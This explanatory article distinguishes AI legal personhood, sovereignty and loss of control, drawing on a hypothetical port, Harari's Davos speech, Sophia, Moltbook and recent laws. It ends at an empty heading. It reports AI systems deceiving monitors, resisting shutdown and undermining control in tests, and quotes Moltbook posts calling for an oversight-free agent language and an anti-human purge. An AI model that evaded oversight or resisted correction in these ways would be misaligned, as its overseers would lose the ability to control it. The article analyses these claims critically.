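# Claims that AI will be given sovereign power or legal personhood, and the fears of losing control behind them

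## Legal personhood, sovereign power and loss of control are different things

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, handle payments and plan warehouse work, and people publicly disagree about what standing these systems should have. Some predict that governments will recognise AI systems as legal persons, much as they recognise companies. Others expect AI to receive the power to rule, or think that courts, ministries and firms will stop mattering once machines do their work. These predictions share an underlying worry, almost as old as computing, that people might build machines they cannot direct or stop.

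The predictions use terms from law, political philosophy and engineering that mean different things. In law, a person is something that can own things and go to court. In political philosophy, sovereignty is the right to make the final decision. In engineering, control means actually determining the outcome. Someone who confuses these meanings can make recognizing an AI as a legal person sound like a transfer of power, or make an AI seem safe because it lacks that recognition.

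An imaginary container port can show how legal personhood, sovereign power and loss of control differ. An AI system assigns berths to arriving ships, directs the cranes and tugs, and sets the order in which containers leave by truck or rail. The same software can have very different legal status and very different degrees of control over the port.

### The legal person as a bundle

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Human beings qualify by being human, and lawyers call them natural persons. Other legal persons have that status because a legal system gave it to them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, a chapter on AI and the history of legal personality, gives corporations as the most common example and adds religious bodies, governments and international organisations. He also lists some that are not groups of people,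 including temples in India and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. None of these needs a mind of its own to be a legal person. A company, for example, is an entry in a register to which the law attaches property, debts and a name to use in lawsuits, and its directors do the thinking.

Legal personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, the public body that reviews the law there and proposes reforms, listed what the bundle typically includes: owning property, acquiring rights and owing obligations, entering contracts, suing and being sued, and being liable to punishment (Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). The Commission added that different kinds of legal person can hold different bundles. A company can own a warehouse but cannot marry, and a small child who inherits a house needs an adult to sell it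 on the child's behalf.

The legal philosopher Visa Kurki has developed this view most fully. *Why Things Can Hold Rights* argues that legal personality is a matter of degree, and *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (Kurki 2019) applies the idea to machines. At one end of his scale, an AI is a tool with the same legal standing as a pen used to sign a contract. At the other end, it owns property, makes contracts, sues, and is liable for its own wrongs. Kurki imagines a stock-trading AI that calculates that insider trading will be profitable even allowing for the risk of a fine. The authorities catch it, and the AI pays the fine and the compensation while its designers owe nothing. Between these ends are many other arrangements, such as an AI that may sign for a company as an employee does. Legal personality can even consist of burdens alone. Kurki's example is the enslaved people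 of the American South, whom courts punished for crimes although the law otherwise treated them as property.

Some parts of the bundle are useless without others. As Kurki notes, a fine has no effect on an AI that cannot own money, though a court could still order someone to disable it. Chesterman makes the same point about damages. If a self-driving car were a legal person with no assets, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to seek damages from the car.

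The short definition of a legal person is known to be too broad. Laws against cruelty arguably give animals rights, yet lawyers do not count a dog as a legal person. Kurki therefore thinks that having a right or two is not enough to make something a legal person. In his view, a law against tormenting household robots would not by itself make the robots persons, even if they could feel pain. They probably would be persons if nobody could own them any longer and if trying to shut one down counted as attempted homicide.

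Limited liability is separate from legal personhood, though people often mistake it for part of it. It is the rule that a company's owners normally lose no more than they put in when the company cannot pay its debts. Britain still allows unlimited companies, which are legal persons whose members must cover the debts if the company fails. If shareholders put £1 million into a limited shipping company that later owes £5 million and has £1 million left, the creditors go £4 million short and the shareholders lose only their original million. Chesterman mentions that courts can lift this protection, or "pierce the corporate veil", when someone has used the company for fraud or injustice. Limited liability matters to the AI debate mainly because of the AI-run company, in which an AI agent manages the business but the company, not the AI, is the legal person.

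New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* declares the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua, a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. The Act settles historical claims against the Crown by Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river. *Fluid Personality* (Collins and Esterling, 2019) describes the Act as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person, and notes that the river can now sue those who harm it.

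The river can act in law only through people, so the Act creates an office, Te Pou Tupua, whose two holders act and speak in the river's name. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one and a government minister nominates the other. The holders also look after the parts of the riverbed that the Crown transferred to the river, and manage its fund. The office is responsible for the river's liabilities, but its holders are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

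The declaration changed much less about who controls the water. Officials who make decisions affecting the river must now give weight to its status, and under some statutes must "recognise and provide for" it, but they keep their discretion. Unless the Act expressly provides otherwise, it leaves existing private property rights in the river and rights to water unchanged. A farmer who could lawfully draw water before the Act could generally still do so afterwards.

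Kurki doubts that the river is a legal person, even though Parliament declared it one. He holds that only beings of ultimate value, or human groups with a shared project, can have claims against others, and that a body of water is neither. His objection is philosophical and doesn't affect the river's standing in a New Zealand court. But it shows that "legal person" can mean either a status that a legislature confers or one that something has to be fit for. People who predict AI personhood often don't specify which they mean.

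Suppose a parliament does for the port's scheduling system what New Zealand did for the river. An act makes the system a legal person and appoints two trustees to act for it. The system then has a bank account and a contract to supply the port with berth plans, and it can sue if the port does not pay. The harbour master, who directs the traffic, reads these plans each morning but then draws up her own, so the system is a legal person with no control over the ships.

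### Running the port with no status at all

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running code or paying bills, with little step-by-step direction. A program that suggests a berth plan for a ship is an agent in this sense only if it also acts, for example by booking the tugs. In law, however, an agent is someone who acts for another, the principal, and whose acts can bind the principal. An AI agent can bind its user in a similar way without having legal personality. Chesterman points to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, under which contracts made by software are valid although nobody recognises the software as a person. A mistake by the software counts as a mistake by whoever uses it.

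Delegation means handing a decision to someone or something else while keeping at least a formal right to take it back. Managers do this routinely, and most delegation to software is just as ordinary. It becomes a problem when people still have the right to take a decision back but can no longer do so in practice.

In a second version of the port example, there is no act of parliament, and the port company buys the scheduling system as ordinary software. At first the harbour office checks every plan. The plans turn out to be good, so the office checks one in ten, and later approves them all with one click. The two planners who could build a schedule by hand retire, and the company does not replace them. The system now decides where every ship goes, though nobody has formally given it that power and in law it is still a piece of equipment. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?*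 (2025) quotes the Law Commission as saying that AI systems cannot at present be sued or prosecuted. If a crane drops a container on a lorry, the driver has to sue the port company, another company or a human.

Whether the harbour office still has control depends on how control is defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing on the subject never defines it. The paper defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. By its account, this requires the ability to set and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan; and subordinate parts whose goals fit the larger goal.

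A storm that closes two berths would test the harbour office in this way. The staff may be unable to see where the ships are without the system's screens, work out a new order, or get the cranes to follow it. In that case, the only control they have left is clicking to approve. Chin and colleagues also insist that control is always relative to someone and to some level. The office may have lost control of the berths while the transport ministry still controls whether the port opens at all.

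Administrative law already deals with a version of this problem. Public authorities must not "fetter" their discretion, which means that an official with a power to decide must consider the individual case and not apply a policy mechanically. The Law Commission observes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that officials who habitually rely on an AI system's outputs may fetter their discretion in effect, though it admits that it is hard to say how much reliance is too much. If the port is a public body, its officers could act unlawfully by approving every plan without reading it, but this would not give the system any legal authority.

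### Sovereign power

Sovereign power is the final authority to make and enforce rules over a territory and its people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory and names the state as the institution that embodies it. A sovereign is at the top of a legal order, whereas a company or a river with legal personhood has a place within one.

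Sovereignty is a kind of authority, which Philpott, in *The Oxford Handbook of the History of Political Philosophy*, defines in the philosopher Robert Paul Wolff's words as "the right to command and correlatively, the right to be obeyed". Sovereignty therefore depends on right or legitimacy, and power alone is not enough. A gang may decide what happens on a street without having any right to, and a government in exile may have legal authority over a country where it has no practical power.

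Sovereign authority also differs from delegated authority. *Sovereignty* (Ford, 1998), an encyclopedia entry, sets out the traditional view that a sovereign's authority is absolute, perpetual and indivisible, so authority lent for a time is not sovereign. Ford adds that critics have attacked each of these inferences, partly because real states and legal systems seldom fit them; federations, for instance, divide authority. Even a looser definition preserves the distinction between sovereign and delegated authority, which is what matters for AI. Harbour authorities in many countries make byelaws, for example, but nobody considers them sovereign, because a legislature gave them that power and can withdraw it.

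The port's AI system would hold sovereign power only if the constitution made its rulings final on what cargo may enter, what ships must pay and whom the guards may remove from the quay, and if no court, minister or parliament could lawfully overrule it or take the power back. A minister's permission to write the port rules would not be enough. The system would not strictly need the usual rights and duties of a legal person, because law can make a result binding without making its source a person. British election law, for example, settles a tied vote by drawing lots, though the lots cannot own property or sue. But people would have to obey the system. If the guards and crane drivers ignored its rulings, it would have final legal authority over the port without controlling what happened there. A government post for an AI system would ordinarily fall far short of sovereign power, since someone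 above the post can abolish it.

Governments and technology companies use the phrase "sovereign AI" for a country's control over its own AI models, data and computing, so that a foreign supplier or government cannot cut the country off. The state is sovereign in this usage, not the AI. If the port ran its scheduler on domestic servers, with a model trained by a national laboratory, officials might describe the system as sovereign AI, but it would still be equipment. A headline about a government's plans for sovereign AI can easily mislead a reader who has just heard that machines will rule. National ownership also does not protect the harbour office from losing control, because a domestic system can displace its planners as thoroughly as an imported one.

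### Status set against control

The versions of the port differ in both respects, and the last of them divides according to whether anyone obeys.

| The port's AI system | Status in law | Control over the port in fact |
|---|---|---|
| A legal person whose plans the harbour master sets aside | Owns, contracts and sues through trustees | None |
| A scheduler whose plans the office approves unread | None; the port company normally answers for it | Nearly complete over daily traffic |
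| The final source of the port's rules, with staff who obey | Supreme authority inside the port | Extensive |
| The final source of the port's rules, with staff who ignore it | Supreme authority inside the port | None |

Legal status and control can't be inferred from each other. A legislature can grant a legal status quickly, even to something inert. Control depends on screens, passwords, trained staff and habit, and it can change hands without any legal act.

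Legal personhood does not entail a loss of control, but it could make a later shift of control easier to bring about or harder to reverse. An AI that could hold money and make contracts in its own name might use them to gain influence. Chesterman remarks that the corporate form, which people invented to limit risk, now protects power. Anyone who argues that personhood would have a similar effect for AI has to explain the intermediate steps.

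### What loss of control means

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This is the most widely backed definition. Over 100 experts helped to produce the report, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report traces the concern back to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. The definition does not mention legal status, so an AI system could meet it whether it was a legal person, property or stolen software.

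Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them or resisting shutdown. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) includes both in its definition and adds that people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. The drift in the harbour office is passive loss of control. Writers call a similar process across a whole society gradual disempowerment. In this process, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a takeover.

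Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have the capabilities to undermine control, must tend to use them that way, and must operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding system is, what the AI can reach, and what its operators permit it to do. In the port, for example, it depends on whether the scheduler can drive the cranes directly, open accounts with cloud providers or pay suppliers without a signature. The operator can grant or refuse any of these permissions whether or not the system is a legal person.

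Experts disagree widely about how likely the severe scenarios are. Some think human extinction is plausible; others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. *The Singapore Consensus*, six months later, reports that AI systems do use their limited abilities to undermine control in some scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component abilities, not as proof that present systems could cause a full loss of control.

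Chin and colleagues set a lower threshold for loss of control. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superhuman ability can cause this. If the port's scheduler failed one night and nobody could route ships by hand, the harbour office would have lost control of the port, though no AI would have gained it. The definition of Bengio and colleagues would exclude this failure, because no AI system would be operating outside human control. Under either definition, ships would be left waiting offshore even though the harbour office had full legal authority to bring them in.

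## How the claims are made in public

People who make public claims about AI's future legal or political status have different purposes. Someone who says that AI will have legal rights may be making a forecast, and should then give reasons to think that a legislature or court will act. Someone else may say it as a warning, hoping it never happens. An advocate may say it too, and has to show that the change would be good. A seller may say it because they gain if listeners believe it.

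One speaker can have several of these purposes at once. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* describes a proposal by Delaware's Secretary of State and John Nay, the chief executive of Norm Ai, for companies run by AI agents. The two argue for a change in the law, and Nay's firm, which sells AI compliance software, is building the framework for it. That interest is relevant to their prediction that AI-run businesses will otherwise move offshore, though it doesn't refute it.

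### Harari's question at Davos

In January 2026 the historian Yuval Noah Harari spoke about AI to political and business leaders at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. His speech led up to a single question about legal personhood (transcript in Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026).

Harari began by saying that AI is more than a tool. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, he said, but AI is a knife that can decide for itself. He then argued that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people, and it will take over anything made of words, including law and religions based on books. But he added that people also have feelings they cannot put into words, and that he saw no evidence so far that AI systems feel anything.

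Harari also described AI systems as immigrants who will arrive in their millions, at the speed of light and without visas. He said they will bring benefits, such as AI doctors and teachers, but will also take jobs, change the culture and have doubtful loyalties, probably to a company or government in China or the United States. He doubted that these familiar complaints are true of all human immigrants but said they will definitely be true of AI.

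Then he asked the leaders, "Will your country recognize the AI immigrants as legal persons?" He added that AI systems "are obviously not persons", since they have neither a body nor a mind. He defined a legal person much as lawyers do, as an entity with rights such as holding property, filing lawsuits and speaking freely. His examples were companies, rivers in New Zealand and gods in India. Human executives or trustees make the decisions for all of these, but he expects AI systems to be able to run a bank account, a lawsuit or a company by themselves. He asked what other countries would do if the United States made millions of AI systems legal persons and they began founding companies abroad.

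Harari's speech therefore posed a question as a warning and did not recommend personhood. When the moderator, the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, asked for his views on the ethics of giving AI legal rights, he talked about the power of words instead. The phrase "sovereign power" came from Tracey, who called AI a threat to "the sovereign power of our ability to think". She meant people's confidence in their own minds, not authority over a territory.

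Harari's argument is weakest where he moves from what AI can do to what legal status it should have. He said that bots had operated as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade, but they did so without legal recognition, and withholding it would not have removed them. His closing story has the same problem. In the legend, King Vortigern of the Britons hires Anglo-Saxon mercenaries, who notice how weak their employers are and take the country by force. They need no change in legal status to do so. The story illustrates loss of control, which a country could suffer even if it refused to recognize AI as a legal person.

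Religious commentators repeated the speech without some of its conditions. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) states a conditional claim as a flat prediction in its headline, although the article quotes the condition, "If religion is built from words". The article also reports Harari's examples of rivers and gods as legal persons but omits his remark that AI systems are obviously not persons, so a reader could easily conclude that he thought they were.

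On a Christian prophecy blog, BP (2026) went further in *Yuval Harari's Fantasy WEF AI Presentation*, writing that Harari "advances a case for eventually granting personhood to AI". In BP's version, the machines master language and then seek personhood for themselves. BP replies that a computer will never be a true person, because human beings have souls and are made in God's image. Harari was asking about a legal status that governments also give to companies, and he had not claimed that today's machines are true persons. BP's theological objection would apply to someone who thought AI systems deserved rights because they were like people.

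Digital Watch's summary can mislead even careful readers about what he said. It puts a warning to "countries that don't act now" in quotation marks, but the transcript below it contains no such sentence.

### A robot's citizenship

People who believe that a state has already made a machine a legal person usually cite Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. In October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, the moderator told the robot on stage that Saudi Arabia was making it a citizen, and the robot thanked the kingdom. Critics quickly pointed out that Sophia had appeared without the headscarf and male guardian then expected of Saudi women, and that foreign workers who had lived in the country for years had little prospect of citizenship.

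The announcement has no known legal effect. Saudi Arabia did not publish a statute or decree specifying what the robot could own, sign or be sued for, and Hanson Robotics continued to exhibit it as the company's machine. Citizenship would also have been an odd place to start, because it gives a person rights in a state, such as a passport and residence, and presupposes someone able to hold them. Sophia received the title of citizen without such rights. The event did succeed as publicity for a government seeking foreign investors and a manufacturer seeking customers.

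### The manifestos on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, runs the software company Octane AI. Within days the site claimed 1.5 million agents, and people were circulating screenshots of the agents' posts. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* quotes a thread called "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", in which an agent named Evil declared that "Humans are a failure" and are made of "rot and greed". Other agents announced their own fictional rule over the platform. Futurism reported posts that proposed an agent-only language free of human oversight, and one that urged other AIs to "join the revolution!" Other posts founded a mock crustacean religion, the Church of Molt, which still had 63 unfilled seats for prophets.

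The security company Wiz soon reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register more agents with a simple program, and people could pose as agents because the site did not check whether a poster was an AI. Its database was also open to the internet, so an outsider could take over any account or rewrite any post. Wiz's researchers showed that they could change posts by editing some.

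None of this establishes who wrote a particular manifesto. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out from the timing of posts. The agents ran on OpenClaw, software that had them check the site every four hours or more. An agent should therefore post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner keeps stepping in. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours and typically vary by half an hour, the coefficient is about 0.13. An account that posts five times in one hour and then once more after two days has a coefficient of about 2.

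Li classed accounts with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were ambiguous. The talk of machine consciousness, the crustacean religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular accounts. The earliest anti-human manifesto came from an ambiguous account, with a coefficient of 0.88. Such material made up 0.43% of posts before a 44-hour shutdown in early February and 0.06% afterwards. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so Li takes the fall as evidence that people had been sustaining such posts.

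These results make it likely that humans prompted much of the famous material, but the method is less reliable than the percentages suggest. The timing scores showed no relation to the posts' content or the owners' characteristics, so Li relies on the shutdown to validate them. But Li reports in one place that the human-influenced agents came back first and in another that the autonomous ones did. The end of a fad would also produce a sharp fall in manifestos.

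An agent that posts on a schedule can still repeat what its owner wants. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". An owner who writes a misanthropic character into such a file can get a manifesto without dictating it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a related complaint by one of the site's agents, which mocked the other agents' manifestos for appearing at three in the morning and at weekends, when their owners had closed their laptops.

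Some observers thought the debunking went too far. *Welcome to Moltbook* says that "the bulk of what happened on Moltbook was real", though it accepts that a person might have engineered any given viral post. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* says that many of the most popular posts about the site on X were fake, and that several about agents wanting private communication appear to have been advertising commercial services. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes looking at causes and effects rather than at whether the agents meant what they wrote. By that test, the purge manifesto matters very little, since nobody has connected it to any action outside the forum. The exposed passwords mattered more, because they let strangers take control of agents that had access to their owners' affairs.

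### Who gains from the claims

Claims that AI will inevitably surpass or replace people have drawn political criticism. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that the people who most loudly predict superintelligence, an AI that outdoes people at every kind of thinking, are those building it. He calls their forecasts "politics masked as predictions". He argues that an arrival date five to twenty years away is near enough to justify huge investment now and far enough off to postpone accountability, and that money and researchers then move from alternatives to the predicted technology, which helps the forecast come true. Meanwhile, he says, governments neglect people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm directs.

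O'Sullivan's best evidence is the struggle over OpenAI in November 2023. The board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned, and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that investors' interests prevail over talk of protecting humanity when the two conflict.

People other than the builders also talk this way. Salib and Goldstein (2026) cite an article that Salib wrote with two other law scholars, titled "OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) A speaker's financial interest doesn't make a forecast false. Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, rejects the belief that superintelligence is inevitable but stresses how fast AI has improved, from systems that could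 barely write a sentence to "autonomous cybercrime" in five years. O'Sullivan could accept that progress, since he writes that his case does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He claims that people choose what to build and who controls it.

That argument is especially strong for legal personhood, which requires a decision by a legislature or a court. Anyone who calls it inevitable is predicting what those officials will decide. Losing control through gradual delegation is harder to describe as a choice, because it can result from thousands of small decisions by people who never considered their combined effect.

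The economist Peter C. Earle, writing in The Daily Economy in autumn 2026, makes a narrower accusation, suspecting a commercial motive behind hints that AI may be conscious. He relies on a New York Times report that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had spent months meeting religious scholars under nondisclosure agreements to persuade them that its models "think and feel". His article includes no response from the company. Earle argues that if governments came to see AI models as possibly conscious, the makers would become something like guardians, needing licences, audits and outside reviews that established companies can afford and newcomers often cannot. He thinks the firms would profit most if nobody ever settled whether AI is conscious. Mises Wire similarly argues that special rules for AI companions would benefit a few developers and advocacy groups at taxpayers' expense.

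Other writers think companies have the opposite incentive, because they profit by calling their products mere tools. The law firm Akerman warns businesses that treating AI as a possible object of moral concern could strand "trillions of dollars" of AI assets under new legal and political constraints. Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* quotes the philosopher Robert Long, who says people have a poor record of compassion towards unfamiliar beings "when there's money to be made by not caring".

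Which account is right depends on the rule a government adopts. A costly licence would protect the companies that already have one. A ban on deleting or retraining a model without regard for its interests would most restrict the companies with the most models. Earle lists such a restriction among the questions that might arise, though it fits poorly with his argument. There would be more reason for his suspicion if companies supported the licences and opposed the restrictions. Researchers disagree about whether models are conscious, and the companies' motives cannot settle that question. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* summarises coverage in which the philosopher Jeff Sebo says current systems are unlikely to be conscious but expects the idea to become more plausible, while Henry Shevlin considers it dogmatic to be certain that they are not.

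### What surveys have asked

Polls give some idea of how the public receives these claims, though the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of 3,500 American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel. About one in five believed that some existing systems were sentient, and 69% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The question about rights therefore concerned a kind of AI that most respondents did not think existed and did not want developed. The answers are little evidence of whether the same people would let a program that cannot feel, such as scheduling software, own property.

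For *European Tech Insights 2021*, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour, although 69% of British respondents were against. Some of those in favour may mainly have wanted fewer politicians, and an AI with some of the seats would be far from sovereign. Both surveys predate the AI agents of 2026, and opinion may have moved since.

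### Five questions for a headline

A law that gave an AI system rights or authority would have to settle five questions that headlines usually leave out: who would declare the new status, under what power, which rights it would include, who would be responsible for harm, and whether anyone could revoke it. The last question matters most for claims about sovereignty. The table applies all five to headlines from The Next Web on Delaware, The Christian Post on Harari's speech, and The Express Tribune on Moltbook ("AI agents build religions, publish manifesto on humanity").

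| Question | Delaware's "legal identity" for AI agents | AI "will take over religion, law and jobs" | The Moltbook manifesto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would declare it? | The state, with a committee of officials admitting each company | Nobody, for religion and jobs; a legislature or court, if AI judgments were to bind people | Nobody; an account posted it |
| Under what power? | State company law | Public law, for binding judgments only | None |
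| Which rights? | To own property, make contracts and sue, but not to run a bank | None in the headline; Harari mentioned property, lawsuits and free speech | None |
| Who answers for harm? | The company, and in some cases the person or firm behind it | Harari did not say | People or companies, under existing law |
| Can anyone revoke it? | Yes; officials could suspend a company or seek its dissolution, and the scheme would end after 30 months | Harari warned that it would soon be too late to decide, without explaining why a law could not be repealed | There is no status to revoke |

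The Delaware headline does best, though it misidentifies the new legal person, which would be the company. The Christian Post's headline gives few answers because it mostly describes AI displacing people, which requires no declaration. More useful questions about that claim are how much judges, clergy and employers already depend on AI, and whether they could still work without it. Readers of the Moltbook manifesto would learn more by asking who had the account's password and what else the agent could access. Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read the agents' private messages, some of which contained working credentials for outside services.

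## What the law now says about AI as a legal person

No country or state appears to have made an AI system a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) found only one purported exception, the robot Sophia's Saudi citizenship. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) reports that no court has granted an AI personhood.

The most direct way to make AI a legal person would be through legislation, which is how New Zealand gave the Whanganui River that status. In some countries a court could do it too. Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the Atrato River has rights, and Indian courts have long allowed Hindu deities to own temple property. American judges have been more reluctant. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, as a person who could challenge her confinement. Liebman observes that courts in such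 cases repeatedly tell advocates to ask the legislature instead.

A company registry might accidentally give an AI something close to legal personhood, because registrars mostly check that the forms are complete, not who will make the company's decisions. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued that someone could found an American limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. The registry would have registered a company, not an AI, but the AI could use the company's legal rights.

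### Europe's "electronic persons"

The best-known official proposal for AI personhood is in a resolution on robotics that the European Parliament (2017) adopted that February. The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so it asked the European Commission, which can, to draft rules on who pays when a robot causes harm. Paragraph 59 asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" and listed six. Five dealt with compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for firms that pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was a special legal status "in the long run", under which the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

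The Parliament asked for a study of electronic personhood but did not endorse the idea. Paragraph 56 states that, at least for the present, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". An annex sets out what the Parliament wanted in the law itself, including compulsory insurance backed by a fund, but does not mention electronic persons.

The idea still alarmed many experts. Nevejans wrote a letter protesting against paragraph 59(f), as she explains in *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*. By April 2018, more than 150 specialists in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed it, and Euronews (2018) quoted their view that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". By June it had 257 signatories, according to RENFORCE (2018), a research group at Utrecht University. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on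 science fiction* reported that the signatories also accused the Parliament of "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how much they can teach themselves.

The letter discussed modelling a robot's legal personhood on that of a human being or a company. Under the human model, the robot might acquire human rights, which the signatories thought would contradict the European Convention on Human Rights. Under the company model, there would have to be human beings behind the robot "to represent and direct it", in the translation by UP' Magazine.

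Neither argument is decisive. Companies already have some Convention rights, such as the protection of property, without being treated as human beings. Company law has so far required humans behind a company, but a legislature could change that. The duty to pay for damage described in paragraph 59(f) is also much narrower than either model.

The signatories had a stronger argument when they warned that personhood would let manufacturers avoid liability, a warning that MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018) also reported. If a manufacturer puts €100,000 into a robot's fund and the robot causes €1 million of damage, the victims need to be able to sue the manufacturer for the rest. The Parliament had partly foreseen this problem, since it insisted that, in cases other than property damage, victims should not receive less compensation merely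 because a machine had harmed them.

The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In October 2020 the European Parliament resolved that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is based on the same assumption. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" and places its main duties on "providers", who develop such systems or have them developed, and "deployers", who use them. Providers and deployers must be natural persons, legal persons or public bodies, and they pay the fines. Deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, will have to assign competent people to oversee the systems. A separate 2024 directive on defective products treats software as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable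 for the injuries it causes.

The AI Act does not ban AI personhood. Member states largely decide which entities their law recognises as persons, and RENFORCE questioned whether the EU has the power to create a new kind of legal person. If a national parliament made an AI system a legal person, the system might qualify as a deployer of other AI systems, which the Act does not provide for.

### The four American laws

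Several American states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood. Idaho acted first, in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Representative Tammy Nichols's first bill denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", among other things. Because that wording could have covered human beings and companies, she introduced a corrected bill within a week. The law, codified in the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), provides that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence protects companies, municipalities and other entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022.

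North Dakota's legislators first drafted a similar ban, which listed corporations among the things that could not be persons but exempted existing corporations in the next section. The version they passed in 2023, *House Bill No. 1361*, only defines "person" in the state's code. The term covers individuals, organisations and government bodies but not AI, animals, inanimate objects or the environment. Liebman points out that the definition doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood.

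Utah's law goes furthest. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars any "governmental entity", including the courts and the Legislature, from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising that AI has it. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. The law defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another person, such as a company. It is unclear whether this forbids giving an AI a single right, such as the right to hold a bank account, or only the full set of rights and obligations.

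The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues in its lawsuit, *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), that the law is unconstitutional on its face. Its objections include that the law is vague and violates the separation of powers.

Tennessee's original bill would have excluded AI from the legal meanings of "person", "life" and "natural person". The state Senate cut this to "person" alone on 6 April 2026, according to *SB 837* (2025) on the bill tracker LegiList. The amended bill became law later that month and excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate. Of the four laws, only Tennessee's concerns machines alone.

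Published totals differ because people count different things at different times. Liebman counts two laws, Idaho's and Utah's, because he includes only those that forbid granting AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* refers to "at least nine" states but combines laws with bills, and lists Tennessee's as still pending. Parham (2026), in *People Are ‘Marrying’ Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them*, counts 23 bills since 2022, several of which came from the same state. The most recent count, in AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), gives bills in 12 states and laws in four. As of 1 September 2026, four states had enacted laws denying that AI is a person. Idaho and Utah prohibited granting AI personhood, while North Dakota and Tennessee defined "person" to exclude AI.

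### The bills in Ohio and Missouri

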